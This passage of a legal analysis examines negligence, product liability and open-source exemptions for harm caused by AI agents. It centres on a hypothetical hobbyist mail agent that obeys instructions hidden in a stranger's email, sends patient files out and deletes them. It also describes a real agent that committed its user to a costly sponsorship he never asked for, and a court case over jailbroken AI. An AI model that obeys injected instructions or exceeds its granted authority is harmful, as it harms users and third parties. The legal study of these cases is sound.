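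The choice matters especially for AI, because developers can often predict that a model will fail but not how. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) asks whether AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for existing tort doctrines to handle it. *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* (Lior, 2024) concedes that AI systems are harder to predict because they are opaque, but argues that the doctrines are flexible enough, as they were for earlier inventions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) attributes to Lior the more specific claim that AI systems' failures to do what people want are foreseeable as a class, even if each particular failure is not.

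This answer works well against a developer who says that no one could have predicted the exact output. But if the class is "AI failures", it includes every consequence, and the limit on types of harm disappears. The shotgun example suggests a better way to describe the class, which is by the reason the precaution was worth taking. A confirmation step before deletion is worth adding because people lose mail that matters to them and to others. That description clearly covers the clinic's files and less clearly covers the patient's injury. It excludes an injury to an employee who trips over a chair while running to switch the agent off.

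Yao accepts that class-level foreseeability helps to establish a duty, but replies that it does not divide fault among several parties. In one of Yao's examples, taken from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Anyone could foresee that an agent with freedom to negotiate might overspend. That is a reason for its developer to add a spending limit, but a court cannot work out from it how much of the bill belongs to the developer and how much to Heyneman.

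Yao would have courts decide who is responsible from the interaction log, the timed record of a user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. For the specific harmful step, the court would ask whether the user had set an overall goal, whether a chain of recorded steps connected that goal to the harm, and whether the step stayed within the permissions granted. It would also ask whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible act or one that affects third parties, without asking for confirmation. If the agent pursued an aim that the user had never set, the user would not be responsible for its conduct and the developer would face strict product liability.

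On the mail-agent facts, the log would show that an employee wanted a tidy inbox and the agent sent patient files to a stranger. No chain of ordinary reasoning connects the two, and the agent deleted files irreversibly without asking. Under Yao's scheme, responsibility would therefore tend to fall on "the developer" rather than the clinic, but the scheme gives much less guidance on which developer. In the Davos case, Yao lists the developer, the tool provider and the deployer as possible defendants without dividing the loss between them. The patient's lawyer would need to know how to divide it between an upstream company and a hobbyist. A weekend project is also quite likely to have no proper log, and the scheme treats missing logs as evidence of defective design and would allow an inference against whoever controlled the logging.

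### Whether AI agents make foreseeability unworkable

Several scholars think the problem remains however the harm is described. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, uses the term "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harms that a machine causes in ways its maker could not predict. On this account, neither the developer nor the user can foresee what an agent will do, and the agent is not a legal person, so nobody is responsible. Krook is writing about criminal law, where guilt often depends on what someone intended or knew. Negligence doesn't require intent or knowledge, so a person can be careless about a danger without knowing what form it will take.

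Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that courts can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls the output or the manufacturer can foresee the uses. Agents that adapt as they go weaken both the user's control and the manufacturer's ability to foresee uses. Their example is a contract-drafting system that gradually takes on financial forecasting, at which point, they say, the idea of a fixed intended use becomes meaningless. They would replace the search for individual causes with strict liability for enterprises or no-fault compensation schemes in particular sectors. In a companion article, *Operational Agency* (2026), they suggest a more conservative method, in which courts would treat an agent's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Its safety architecture, for instance, would help show whether those people had taken proper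 care.

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* (2026) starts from the premise that AI makes unusual mistakes, and proposes basing liability on why the AI failed. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* places more of the responsibility on developers, because they often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability. It proposes that courts relax the foreseeability requirement for people injured by autonomous agents, most urgently when deciding whether a duty exists. The Third Restatement's drafters went further and urged judges to leave foreseeability out of duty decisions entirely, but many state courts still consider it.

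These arguments fit the upstream developer better than the hobbyist. Ramakrishnan points out that people use general-purpose models for so many things that their makers can hardly foresee, or insure against, every misuse, whereas the maker of a narrow system has a limited range to consider. A mail agent is a narrow system even when it runs on a general-purpose model. The agent also kept to the purpose the hobbyist had built it for, forwarding and deleting mail, and went wrong only in its choice of messages and recipient. The upstream company, not the hobbyist, traded predictability for accuracy when training the model.

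Unpredictability may be a poor defence. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a system despite a serious risk that no one knows how to reduce can itself be careless, and quotes a British judge's remark that if cricket on a certain ground creates a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". The cricket club won that case because balls had so rarely left the ground. Weil argues instead that negligence does not apply where no reasonable precaution existed, which is one of his reasons for preferring strict liability. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had answered a lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour by calling it impossible to predict or prevent; the developers said they had taken reasonable precautions. The disagreement between Ramakrishnan and Weil doesn't affect the mail-agent case, since a precaution existed and would have cost $4,000 of work.

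### Whether the missing precaution caused the loss

The claimant must show that the hobbyist's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the agent did. On the facts assumed here, the hobbyist was careless in leaving out the confirmation step, but not in publishing the agent in itself. The patient and the clinic therefore have to show that the step would probably have prevented their losses.

On the assumed figures, the step cuts the chance of such a loss from 1% to 0.2%. If the step never creates new losses, it would have prevented 80% of the losses that happen without it. That is more than half, so the claimants meet the usual standard and can recover in full, even though one in five such losses would have happened anyway.

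Now suppose that users approve most requests without reading them, so that the step lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.6%. The step would still have been well worth adding, because it reduces the expected loss by $40,000 for $4,000 of work. But it would have prevented only 40% of the losses, so on a strict view of the evidence, the claimants would recover nothing from a developer who was plainly careless. They would recover only if the step lowered the risk below 0.5%.

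Courts often soften this requirement. The best-known statement comes from a 1998 federal appeal over the death of Patricia Zuchowicz, who had received twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Her lawyers could link her fatal lung disease to the drug, but they had more difficulty showing that the excess dose had caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

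Ramakrishnan collects other examples. In cases about missing warnings, many courts presume that the victim would have read and followed a proper one. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court ordered full damages, although a search might well have failed. Judges have been most flexible when a strict rule would exclude a whole category of deserving claimants, as with asbestos. Juries also tend to decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation.

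Weil argues that this part of the test will protect AI developers because nobody can trace the relevant causes through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that this overlooks how often courts have relaxed the burden of proof when claimants faced similar difficulties. The claimants may need little of this leniency for precautions outside the model. An expert could add a confirmation step to a copy of the agent, send it the malicious message, and see whether it stopped to ask. The expert could not test whether a busy clinic employee would have read the question before clicking "yes", but a court might extend the presumption about warnings to fill that gap. The claim against the upstream developer is harder to prove because the claimants would need to show that more safety training would have made the model ignore this particular message.

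The patient also has to prove that the deletion led to the missed treatment and that the missed treatment led to the injury. If the clinic had a second record of the appointment and failed to check it, the hobbyist will argue that the clinic caused the injury. A jury might well divide the fault between them.

### Financial losses

The clinic's deleted files are exactly the kind of harm that the confirmation step was meant to prevent. But much of what the clinic wants to recover is lost income, which the economic loss rule usually excludes even when it was foreseeable.

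Ramakrishnan traces the modern rule through decisions by Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo. In 1927 Holmes refused compensation to people who had hired a steamboat and lost the use of it after a dry dock carelessly damaged the propeller, which belonged to the boat's owner. In 1931 Cardozo rejected the claim of a lender who had relied on careless accountants' figures, because the accountants had no special relationship with the lender. After the Buffalo flood, owners of flooded property won in 1964, but four years later the same court rejected claims for the extra cost of moving and replacing grain while wreckage blocked the river.

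Software often causes losses like those of the lender and the grain companies. A faulty program may halt sales, misprice stock or make a firm miss a deadline without damaging anything physical. Ramakrishnan compares the developer of an AI agent that defrauds a stranger with a stock trader whose escaped parrot happens to utter market tips. Someone who loses money by following the tips has no claim against the trader, and under the traditional rule the agent's victim has none against its careless developer. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole".

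The patient avoids the problem because the medical bills and lost wages follow from a bodily injury. The clinic would have to argue that its deleted files were damaged property and that the lost income followed from that damage. American courts have disagreed, mostly in disputes over insurance policies, about whether lost data counts as property damage. If the files were only copies and the clinic could restore them, its argument is even weaker.

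Other patients, whose files the agent also sent to a stranger, may have weaker claims than either of them because they may suffer only worry. Negligence law compensates emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. In a 2011 New Jersey case, the court held that a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians owed them no duty to avoid the resulting distress. Some courts have made exceptions for data breaches, which could help these patients, but mainly against the clinic, which held their records.

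Ramakrishnan wants judges to narrow the gap by giving developers a duty to take care that their agents don't do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. This duty would clearly cover an agent that invents a fraud to keep its user's business profitable. Whether it would help the clinic is less clear, because the mail agent followed a stranger's instructions and so resembles a clerk who falls for a trick more than one who steals. The proposal is also aimed at companies that develop general-purpose models, and a court might hesitate to extend it to someone who gave away a few hundred lines of code.

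If $7 million of the $10 million were the clinic's lost income, applying the economic loss rule would leave at most $3 million to claim. Either sum would ruin someone who owns $50,000, so the rule matters more to a defendant who can pay, such as the upstream developer.

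## Negligence and product liability when software is given away

The mail agent was free. American law only partly supports the view, held by many people, that someone who gives a tool away shouldn't have to answer for it as a seller would. Open-source programmers have mostly worked on that assumption. Product liability usually won't reach a hobbyist, because it applies to people who are in business. But a hobbyist can still be liable for negligence, since no general rule excuses carelessness because the software was given away.

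### The standard of care for an amateur

The objective standard described earlier doesn't excuse defendants for being unpaid, but it does consider the kind of work they do. Choi suggests that a court might expect people who train models to know what someone with a doctorate in machine learning knows, but compare people who clean training data with an ordinary high-school or college graduate. The hobbyist didn't train a model, so the fair comparison is with a reasonable builder of mail agents. Such a person needn't understand how models learn, but by 2026 would know that models sometimes follow instructions hidden in an email.

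Courts may raise the standard of care for a particular defendant but rarely lower it. A defendant with unusual skill has to use it, so a hobbyist who works as a security engineer is held to a higher standard than a beginner. Courts lower the standard mainly for children, whom they judge by what is reasonable at their age, though usually not when a child takes up a dangerous adult activity such as driving. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a teenager who publishes an AI agent.

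Choi thinks the customary care standard, a version of negligence applied to doctors and lawyers, may suit AI developers better because AI practices change quickly and builders disagree about them. Under this standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from their profession's established practices. Someone who follows a recognised minority school isn't liable, even if most colleagues disapprove. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, objects that AI makers have no settled norms for responsible release, so they could argue that custom required nothing of them.

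The choice between customary care and ordinary reasonable care could decide the mail-agent case. Under customary care, the hobbyist could point to the well-known agents that didn't ask for confirmation in 2025, but a jury applying ordinary reasonable care may conclude that much of the industry was careless.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

To decide whether a precaution was reasonable, American judges often use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is careless if

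B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the size of the reduction. The confirmation step lowers the chance of a $10 million loss from 1% to 0.2%, so P is 0.8 percentage points and the step prevents an expected loss of $80,000. That is twenty times the $4,000 of work the step costs, so the hobbyist fails the test.

That margin is smaller than it looks, because B includes costs to other people, such as the users interrupted by each confirmation. If 1,000 users each approve 500 requests, at five seconds per request, they spend about 694 hours, worth about $21,000 at $30 an hour. The total burden is then about $25,000, still well under $80,000. If the agent asked ten times as often, the confirmation step would cost more than it saved, which is a good argument for asking only before risky actions.

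The size of the loss is more open to dispute. Courts use the loss that a reasonable person would have expected beforehand, not the one that happened. If the step lowers the chance of harm by 0.8 percentage points, it is worth $4,000 of work only if the expected loss is above $500,000. A hobbyist who reasonably pictured one person losing $20,000 worth of invoices would value the step at $160 and skip it. So the claimants have to show that a reasonable builder would have expected organisations like the clinic to install the agent, or so many individuals that their small losses would add up to that much.

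The formula ignores the developer's wealth. The work is worth 8% of everything the hobbyist owns and would be a trivial expense for a large company, but a court applying the formula treats the two alike. Economists have separately modelled whether people who can't pay large damages have a financial reason to take the precaution. Jurors may be more sympathetic to the hobbyist. Under the standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they simply decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted".

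### What makes a product defective

If the hobbyist had sold the agent as a business, the patient could also try product liability. The Second Restatement of 1965 defined a product as defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For design flaws, most courts have since moved to the risk-utility test, the weighing of risks and benefits mentioned earlier. The Third Restatement of 1998 also requires claimants to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger and kept the benefits. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement. In California, claimants need only show that the design was a substantial factor in their injury, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

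A commercial seller of the mail agent would probably lose under all of these tests. Nobody expects an inbox tidier to send files to a stranger, and the same agent with a confirmation step is an obvious alternative design. A negligence claim would probably succeed too, but Ramakrishnan points out that the jury would then focus on how the developer made, tested and guarded the agent rather than on the finished product. Ignored bug reports would be more prominent in a negligence trial.

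The older consumer test still has supporters. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article on an American Law Institute site, objects that the Third Restatement treats malfunctions as departures from what the manufacturer intended, arguing that this fits physical goods better than intangible ones. For instance, the copy of the mail agent that leaked the files matched the hobbyist's code exactly.

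Ramakrishnan would borrow part of this approach for negligence. When a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, courts should let the jury infer carelessness from that alone. This rule would help people who can't afford experts and would also apply to free software. It works less well when two developers contributed to one agent, since the leak doesn't show whether the model's maker or the hobbyist was careless.

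### The limit to commercial distributors

Section 1 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability covers anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". Under Section 20, a business can be liable without a sale, for example when it gives away a product to promote some other commercial activity. Under the Second Restatement, manufacturers who give away a product in the course of business are as liable as if they had sold it. A comment in the Second Restatement exempts from strict liability a housewife who once sells a neighbour a jar of jam.

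Ramakrishnan applies the same distinction to AI models. A company that gives away a model to increase demand for something else it sells is arguably distributing the model commercially. A release without any commercial motive almost certainly doesn't count as commercial distribution. This assumes that software counts as a product, on which courts have disagreed.

Developers who give software away often have mixed motives. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) cites research suggesting that open-source programmers want reputation and new skills as well as the pleasure of making things. In a 2008 copyright case, a federal appeals court remarked that authors can gain substantial economic benefits from releasing work under free licences. Steinberger had a job at OpenAI about three months after releasing OpenClaw. The hobbyist would probably count as being in business if they sold a hosted version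 of the mail agent, but probably not if they only added a donation button. There is little law on the cases in between.

Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical case to argue against proposals that courts ignore the commercial limit for AI. A developer publishes a model without commercial motive. The model is defective because it reveals the locations of tall buildings even to users who have shown clear signs that they are about to kill themselves. A hobbyist downloads the model and offers it to the public inside a larger application, and a suicidal user comes to harm.

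It seems plausible that D should pay. But product liability extends to everyone who distributes a defective product, including a shop that didn't make it. If courts hold D liable despite D's lack of commercial motive, they have no obvious reason to excuse H for lacking one too. Ramakrishnan finds it much less plausible that H should pay. California courts have imposed strict liability on businesses in the chain of distribution for three policy reasons: the business may be able to make the product safer or press its manufacturer to do so, it may be the only one the victim can sue, and it may be able to spread the cost of compensation. H has no influence over D and nobody to share costs with, so only the victim's need for someone to sue could justify making H pay. Courts could make an exception for people like H, but Ramakrishnan fears that many such exceptions would make the law unpredictable,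 and relies on negligence for non-commercial releases.

The case helps the mail agent's author less than it helps H. H passed on a defect that someone else created, whereas the mail agent's author left out a safeguard that was theirs to add. Liability could lead that author to make the software safer, even if the author couldn't pay damages. The difference between the two developers would matter a great deal in a negligence suit. The mail agent's author would have to defend omitting the safeguard, while the claim against H would depend on whether a reasonable hobbyist would have tested a downloaded model for this behaviour.

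### Sharkey's case for product liability

Sharkey argues from the history of product liability that courts should treat AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can cause. In the nineteenth century, people injured by a defective product could generally sue only if they had a contract with its seller. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in a 1916 case about a Buick, allowing drivers and even pedestrians to sue a car's manufacturer. Strict liability followed in the mid-twentieth century, when mass production had separated buyers from manufacturers. Judges reasoned that manufacturers could test their goods and spread losses through insurance or slightly higher prices, while victims had trouble proving what had gone wrong in a factory.

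Sharkey expects product liability to produce information about a product's dangers. Drug companies learn about new dangers after approval, as larger and more varied groups of patients take a drug, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to keep looking and to tell the regulator. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) develops this comparison with medical products at length. According to a review on Jotwell, she also values product liability for its connection with insurance and because it can place the cost of harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

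Most of these reasons assume that the developer is a company. A hobbyist who publishes free code rarely knows who installed it, has no staff to monitor it, and can't raise prices to cover a loss. Sharkey's argument is therefore stronger against the upstream developer, whose model she would treat as a component of the finished tool. Courts have ruled both ways in component cases. In 2012 California's Supreme Court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves on warships liable for asbestos parts that others had supplied, partly because manufacturers could hardly insure against such open-ended risks. In 2019 the US Supreme Court, applying maritime law to similar equipment, held that manufacturers could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts added later. In the mail-agent case, the upstream company would argue that its model was sound and that the hobbyist had connected it to a mailbox without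 a safeguard, while the patient would argue that a model that follows instructions in strangers' emails is itself defective.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different approaches for different kinds of AI case, and want the availability of insurance to influence how much liability courts impose. They also argue that courts can often avoid the difficulty of seeing inside a model by asking whether the defendant acted reasonably or whether the design was defective. That seems right for the mail agent, since nobody needs to understand how the model works to see that a confirmation step was missing.

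### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Another branch of strict liability doesn't require a sale. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it isn't in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil wants strict liability for harm from advanced AI, largely because of the gaps in negligence discussed above. Economists add that strict liability discourages people from doing too much of a risky activity. Weil accepts that AI may benefit people who don't pay for it, but thinks the government should reward those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, so that victims don't have to subsidise AI.

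Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers bear all the harm from an activity when they receive only part of its benefits. This objection is especially strong when the software is given away. Suppose the hobbyist adds the confirmation step, leaving a 0.2% chance of a $10 million loss, or an expected loss of $20,000. Suppose also that the agent saves its users time worth $100,000, after subtracting the time they spend on confirmations. Society gains $76,000 from the release after subtracting the expected loss and the hobbyist's $4,000 of work. Under strict liability, the hobbyist would receive nothing and face the $20,000 in expected damages on top of the work, whereas under negligence a hobbyist who had taken this care would owe no damages.

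Weil could reply that a negligence rule makes patients pay for keeping other people's inboxes tidy, and that is true of the remaining $20,000. A subsidy would solve both problems in principle, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could administer one precise enough to reward particular useful capabilities. A grant programme for every weekend project seems even less feasible.

Courts have generally been unwilling to apply this kind of strict liability to suppliers. They ask whether the activity itself is dangerous, and a comment in the Third Restatement explains that the danger of guns comes from their improper use, not from selling them. On that reasoning, publishing an AI tool is unlikely to qualify, even when someone uses it to cause serious harm. The requirement that the activity be uncommon also becomes harder to meet as more developers release similar models.

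Legislatures could ignore these precedents, perhaps by limiting strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan finds the boundary hard to draw. A model might be able to attack a power grid without help, find flaws in sophisticated code, or find flaws in simple code, and these abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to do, which is already a factor in negligence. The mail agent would not face strict liability wherever the boundary was drawn, because Ramakrishnan gives efficient email handling as an example of an ordinary capability.

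Free release also makes harm harder to trace to a developer. A company that runs its model on its own servers can log what users do, but when an attacker uses a downloaded model, the victims may never establish which one it was. Developers who fear lawsuits thus have a reason to publish the weights, which is often the riskier choice. Under negligence, a court can at least count an unjustified choice to publish against them, whereas strict liability doesn't depend on whether the choice was justified.

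### Choi's case against an open-source exception

*Tainted Source Code* cites a survey of articles on software liability, none of which supported including open-source developers. Choi would include them under negligence and offers two comparisons to support this.

American courts once exempted charities from liability for negligence. Massachusetts adopted the rule in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. Most of them abandoned it from the 1940s onward, because judges had come to think that doing good did not excuse injuring people, and because hospitals and churches could by then afford liability insurance. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the supposed immunity of open-source AI rests on this discredited doctrine. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, likewise rejects the idea that generative AI is legal or ethical merely because it is open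 source.

The history helps the hobbyist even less than Choi's main argument suggests. Charitable immunity protected institutions, and a generous individual was liable all along. In 1942 a federal appeals court called it strange to excuse the charity and not the charitable person. However, one of the main reasons for abolishing the immunity was that insurance spread the cost among everyone who benefited from the charity. That reason applies less well to a lone programmer, who usually has no such insurance and no organisation to buy it.

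The second comparison is with donated food and blood. Courts never gave food donors a special exemption, and once charitable immunity faded, legislators worried that people would stop donating. California passed a protective law in 1977, and within about a decade every state had one. The states set different thresholds for liability, so Congress passed the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act in 1996. It protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent (especially careless) or cause harm intentionally.

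Blood can transmit infections that no test detects. After a few courts applied strict liability to contaminated blood, nearly every state passed a law barring such liability. Three states had these laws in 1965, and 41 had them by 1972. Hospitals and blood banks still had to take care, and after evidence that blood banks had neglected available safeguards, some judges refused to accept following industry custom as a defense. Choi concludes that lawmakers have repeatedly protected valuable gifts without entirely removing the duty of care.

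Choi's comparison with blood supports liability for intermediaries better than liability for donors. Patients almost always sued the hospital or blood bank, which had money and could test the blood, rather than the donor. Choi also draws this conclusion and regards sites such as GitHub, which Microsoft owns, as the more promising defendants. These sites could verify identities, scan code for known weaknesses and warn when an important project depends on one person. Holding them liable would be a considerable change, because federal law has long protected websites against many claims over what their users post.

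Choi would protect code that researchers share to explain and check their work, because courts have treated some publication of code as free speech. Choi would prefer that researchers share this code on separate academic sites. The mail agent wouldn't qualify for this protection, because the hobbyist published it for people to run.

### The case for sparing donors

A volunteer who expects no income from a tool has little reason to risk a lawsuit by releasing it, since even a successful defence costs money. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn in *Untangling AI Openness* that badly designed liability could crush community projects, because individuals and small teams lack the reserves and insurance that litigation requires. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, if AI liability becomes uninsurable, the richest companies can cover their own losses but new rivals can't.

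Several writers would therefore change the law in developers' favour. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI systems, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. R Street's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields that depend on the level of risk. The European Union already excludes non-commercial open-source software from its product liability rules.

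Choi and the defenders of donors disagree mainly about the value of amateur developers. Choi cites a count in which about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects had a single maintainer, and argues that the world now has too much poor code and too few skilled people maintaining it. He hopes that liability will discourage "casual amateurism". Nobel and colleagues see the loss of small non-commercial projects as one of the main harms that badly designed liability rules could cause.

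Both sides can cite the XZ Utils affair. Lasse Collin maintained this compression tool alone as an unpaid hobby, although hundreds of millions of computers used it. An attacker spent more than two years gaining trust, took over much of the work and in 2024 inserted a backdoor into users' systems, which another programmer discovered before it reached most of them. The affair shows how much can depend on one tired volunteer. But the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't have brought Collin any help, and might have made him hand over the project sooner.

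Nobel and colleagues don't want a general exemption either. They complain that present law most protects the releases that are hardest to reverse, since developers who publish powerful weights and give up all control can say they had no way to prevent later misuse. Developers who also publish their safety tests create evidence for claimants. They suggest penalising reckless releases of high-risk components and protecting the disclosures that outsiders need to check a system. They also consider requiring those who deploy open models to read the available safety information first, and to put more effort into this when the stakes are higher. Such a duty would shift some responsibility to the clinic.

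The choice of standard would matter more to the hobbyist than the choice between negligence and product liability.

| Standard | Existing or proposed use | Likely result for the hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Charities and volunteers generally | Liable if the jury finds that a reasonable builder would have added the step |
| Professional custom | Blood banks in many states | Uncertain, because respectable agents differed on confirmations |
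| Gross negligence | Food donors under federal law | Probably not liable, unless the hobbyist had ignored a clear warning |
| Full exemption | Wu's proposal for non-commercial open-source AI | Not liable |

Choi leans towards the professional standard but regards gross negligence as a workable alternative if lawmakers want to encourage free code. Developers would then have to avoid only the obviously worst practices, and official lists of these are beginning to appear. For small developers, gross negligence seems the better compromise. It would protect a hobbyist who overlooked a sensible precaution, but not one who learned that a hospital was losing files and did nothing. However, some people injured by ordinary carelessness would have no claim against the developer.

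### What an as-is disclaimer can do

Nearly every open-source licence contains an as-is disclaimer. The MIT licence, the most popular on GitHub, disclaims the software authors' liability for damages "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Since the mid-1990s American courts have mostly enforced such terms in mass-market software licences, especially where the loss is purely financial.

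The clinic's lost income is that kind of loss, so the disclaimer would give the hobbyist a defence in addition to the economic loss rule. The clinic could argue that it never agreed to the terms, because an employee installed the agent without reading them or had no authority to accept them. That argument is awkward because the licence also gave the clinic permission to use the code. The clinic would do better to allege gross negligence, which most states don't allow people to disclaim in advance.

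The patient never saw or agreed to the hobbyist's disclaimer, and a contract binds only the people who enter into it, so the disclaimer can't take away the patient's right to sue. Even a buyer who accepted such a disclaimer could often sue a commercial seller for bodily injury, because the Third Restatement gives disclaimers no effect against product liability claims of that kind.

The hobbyist might still use the disclaimer as evidence that the clinic had notice that nobody vouched for the agent, which could persuade a jury to assign the clinic a larger share of the fault. But good and bad software carry the same disclaimer, so it doesn't identify any particular risk. A warning at the top of the project's page that the agent may obey instructions in incoming mail and must not handle medical records would be much more useful to the clinic, and to the hobbyist in court.

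### Volunteer-protection law

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 doesn't protect the hobbyist, because it covers only people who volunteer for a non-profit organisation or a government body, and the hobbyist works for neither. It protects those volunteers from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or deliberate harm, and only if they receive no pay beyond expenses and no more than $500 a year in other benefits. State good Samaritan laws don't protect the hobbyist either, because they generally cover particular charities or acts of charity, such as giving food.

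A developer can get closer to this protection by transferring a project to a non-profit foundation and continuing to work on it unpaid. The Act would then protect the developer for later work, but the injured patient could still sue the foundation. At the OpenClaw Foundation, unpaid contributors may qualify, but full-time staff would not. Steinberger would not have been protected during the months he ran the project alone.

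## What courts have decided about software developers

As of early December 2026, no court anywhere seems to have decided whether a hobbyist must pay for accidental harm done by a free AI tool. The small AI developers taken to court mostly sold a service and were accused of deliberate wrongdoing. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that a Shanghai court jailed the two makers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, after finding obscene material in 3,618 of 12,495 sampled chats. The chatbot had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the appeal court postponed the hearing to get expert opinions, and the appeal still seems undecided. The OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell* (2026)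 reports that in September 2026 a Zhejiang court sentenced six people who had bypassed an AI system's safety controls to make and sell obscene images.

Neither case has much to do with a careless weekend project. The useful decisions involve older software or richer defendants.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to show how weak network security was, and he meant the worm to spread without doing harm. It checked each computer for an existing copy. Morris realised that administrators could block it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same machine. They piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical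 research centres slowed down or crashed. A friend helped him send anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. The clean-up cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

Prosecutors charged Morris under a federal statute that punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. He argued that they had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for New York disagreed and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since made the penalties depend on the offender's state of mind, but someone who deliberately breaks into a computer can still be convicted for causing damage they never intended.

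*Morris* is the closest match to a small experiment causing outsized harm, and unlike most of the cases below, it went through a full trial and appeal. But it doesn't help the patient much, because Morris had entered other people's computers without permission, and the statute made him bear the risk of what followed. The hobbyist did not do this, since the clinic's employee installed the agent. In the mail-agent example, the unknown sender is the person in Morris's position.

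Victims would have had a good negligence case against Morris, since a trial run on a few isolated machines would probably have exposed the mistake. But none is known to have won damages from him, and as a student he could have paid very little.

### Developers of freely released code

#### Tulip Trading

In 2021 Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company controlled by the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, sued the programmers who maintained the free software behind Bitcoin and related networks. The company said that hackers had taken the private keys needed to spend bitcoin worth billions of dollars, and argued that the programmers were obliged to write a patch returning the coins to its control. The programmers replied that they were a loose and changing group of contributors with no such obligation. A High Court judge found no serious issue to try, but the Court of Appeal reversed that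 decision in *Tulip Trading v Van der Laan* (2023).

The appeal judges held only that the claim was arguable. They left it to a trial to decide whether the developers owed bitcoin owners fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that a trustee owes a beneficiary (Wyatt and Whitehouse, *Court of Appeal finds that Bitcoin's developers may owe fiduciary duties*, 2023). DLA Piper's *Take Tulip developers of bitcoin may owe fiduciary duties after all* (2023) quotes the court's suggestion that such a duty might include introducing code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety. This would go well beyond negligence, which usually requires people to avoid causing harm but seldom to rescue anyone.

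The case never went to trial. In separate proceedings, a judge found that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, although he had long claimed to be. The judge wrote that Wright had deliberately produced false documents to support false claims, according to a passage a reader quoted on LWN, a Linux news site. Law360's *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024) reports that Tulip gave notice on 16 April 2024 that it was dropping its case, and that the developers were awarded indemnity costs, which cover more of a party's legal expenses than usual.

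So English law has no ruling that open-source maintainers owe their users such duties. But the case shows how burdensome an arguable claim can be to defend. The developers spent about three years defending themselves against a claimant with a dishonest backer. They had help from a legal defence fund that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had helped set up, but the author of a mail tidier would have no such fund.

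#### Risley v. Uniswap

Uniswap is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as a set of programs on a public blockchain. Anyone can create a token and offer it there. Investors who had bought worthless tokens couldn't identify who had issued them, so they sued the company that wrote the programs, its chief executive and its backers. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed the securities claims in August 2023. She compared the suit to an attempt to hold a payment app liable for a drug deal, as quoted in Latham & Watkins' *Andreessen Horowitz Crypto Org Escape Scam Token Suit*. The appeals court agreed in February 2025, writing that it "defies logic" to blame the developers for a third party's misuse, according to CryptoSlate (2026). But it sent the state-law claims back to her.

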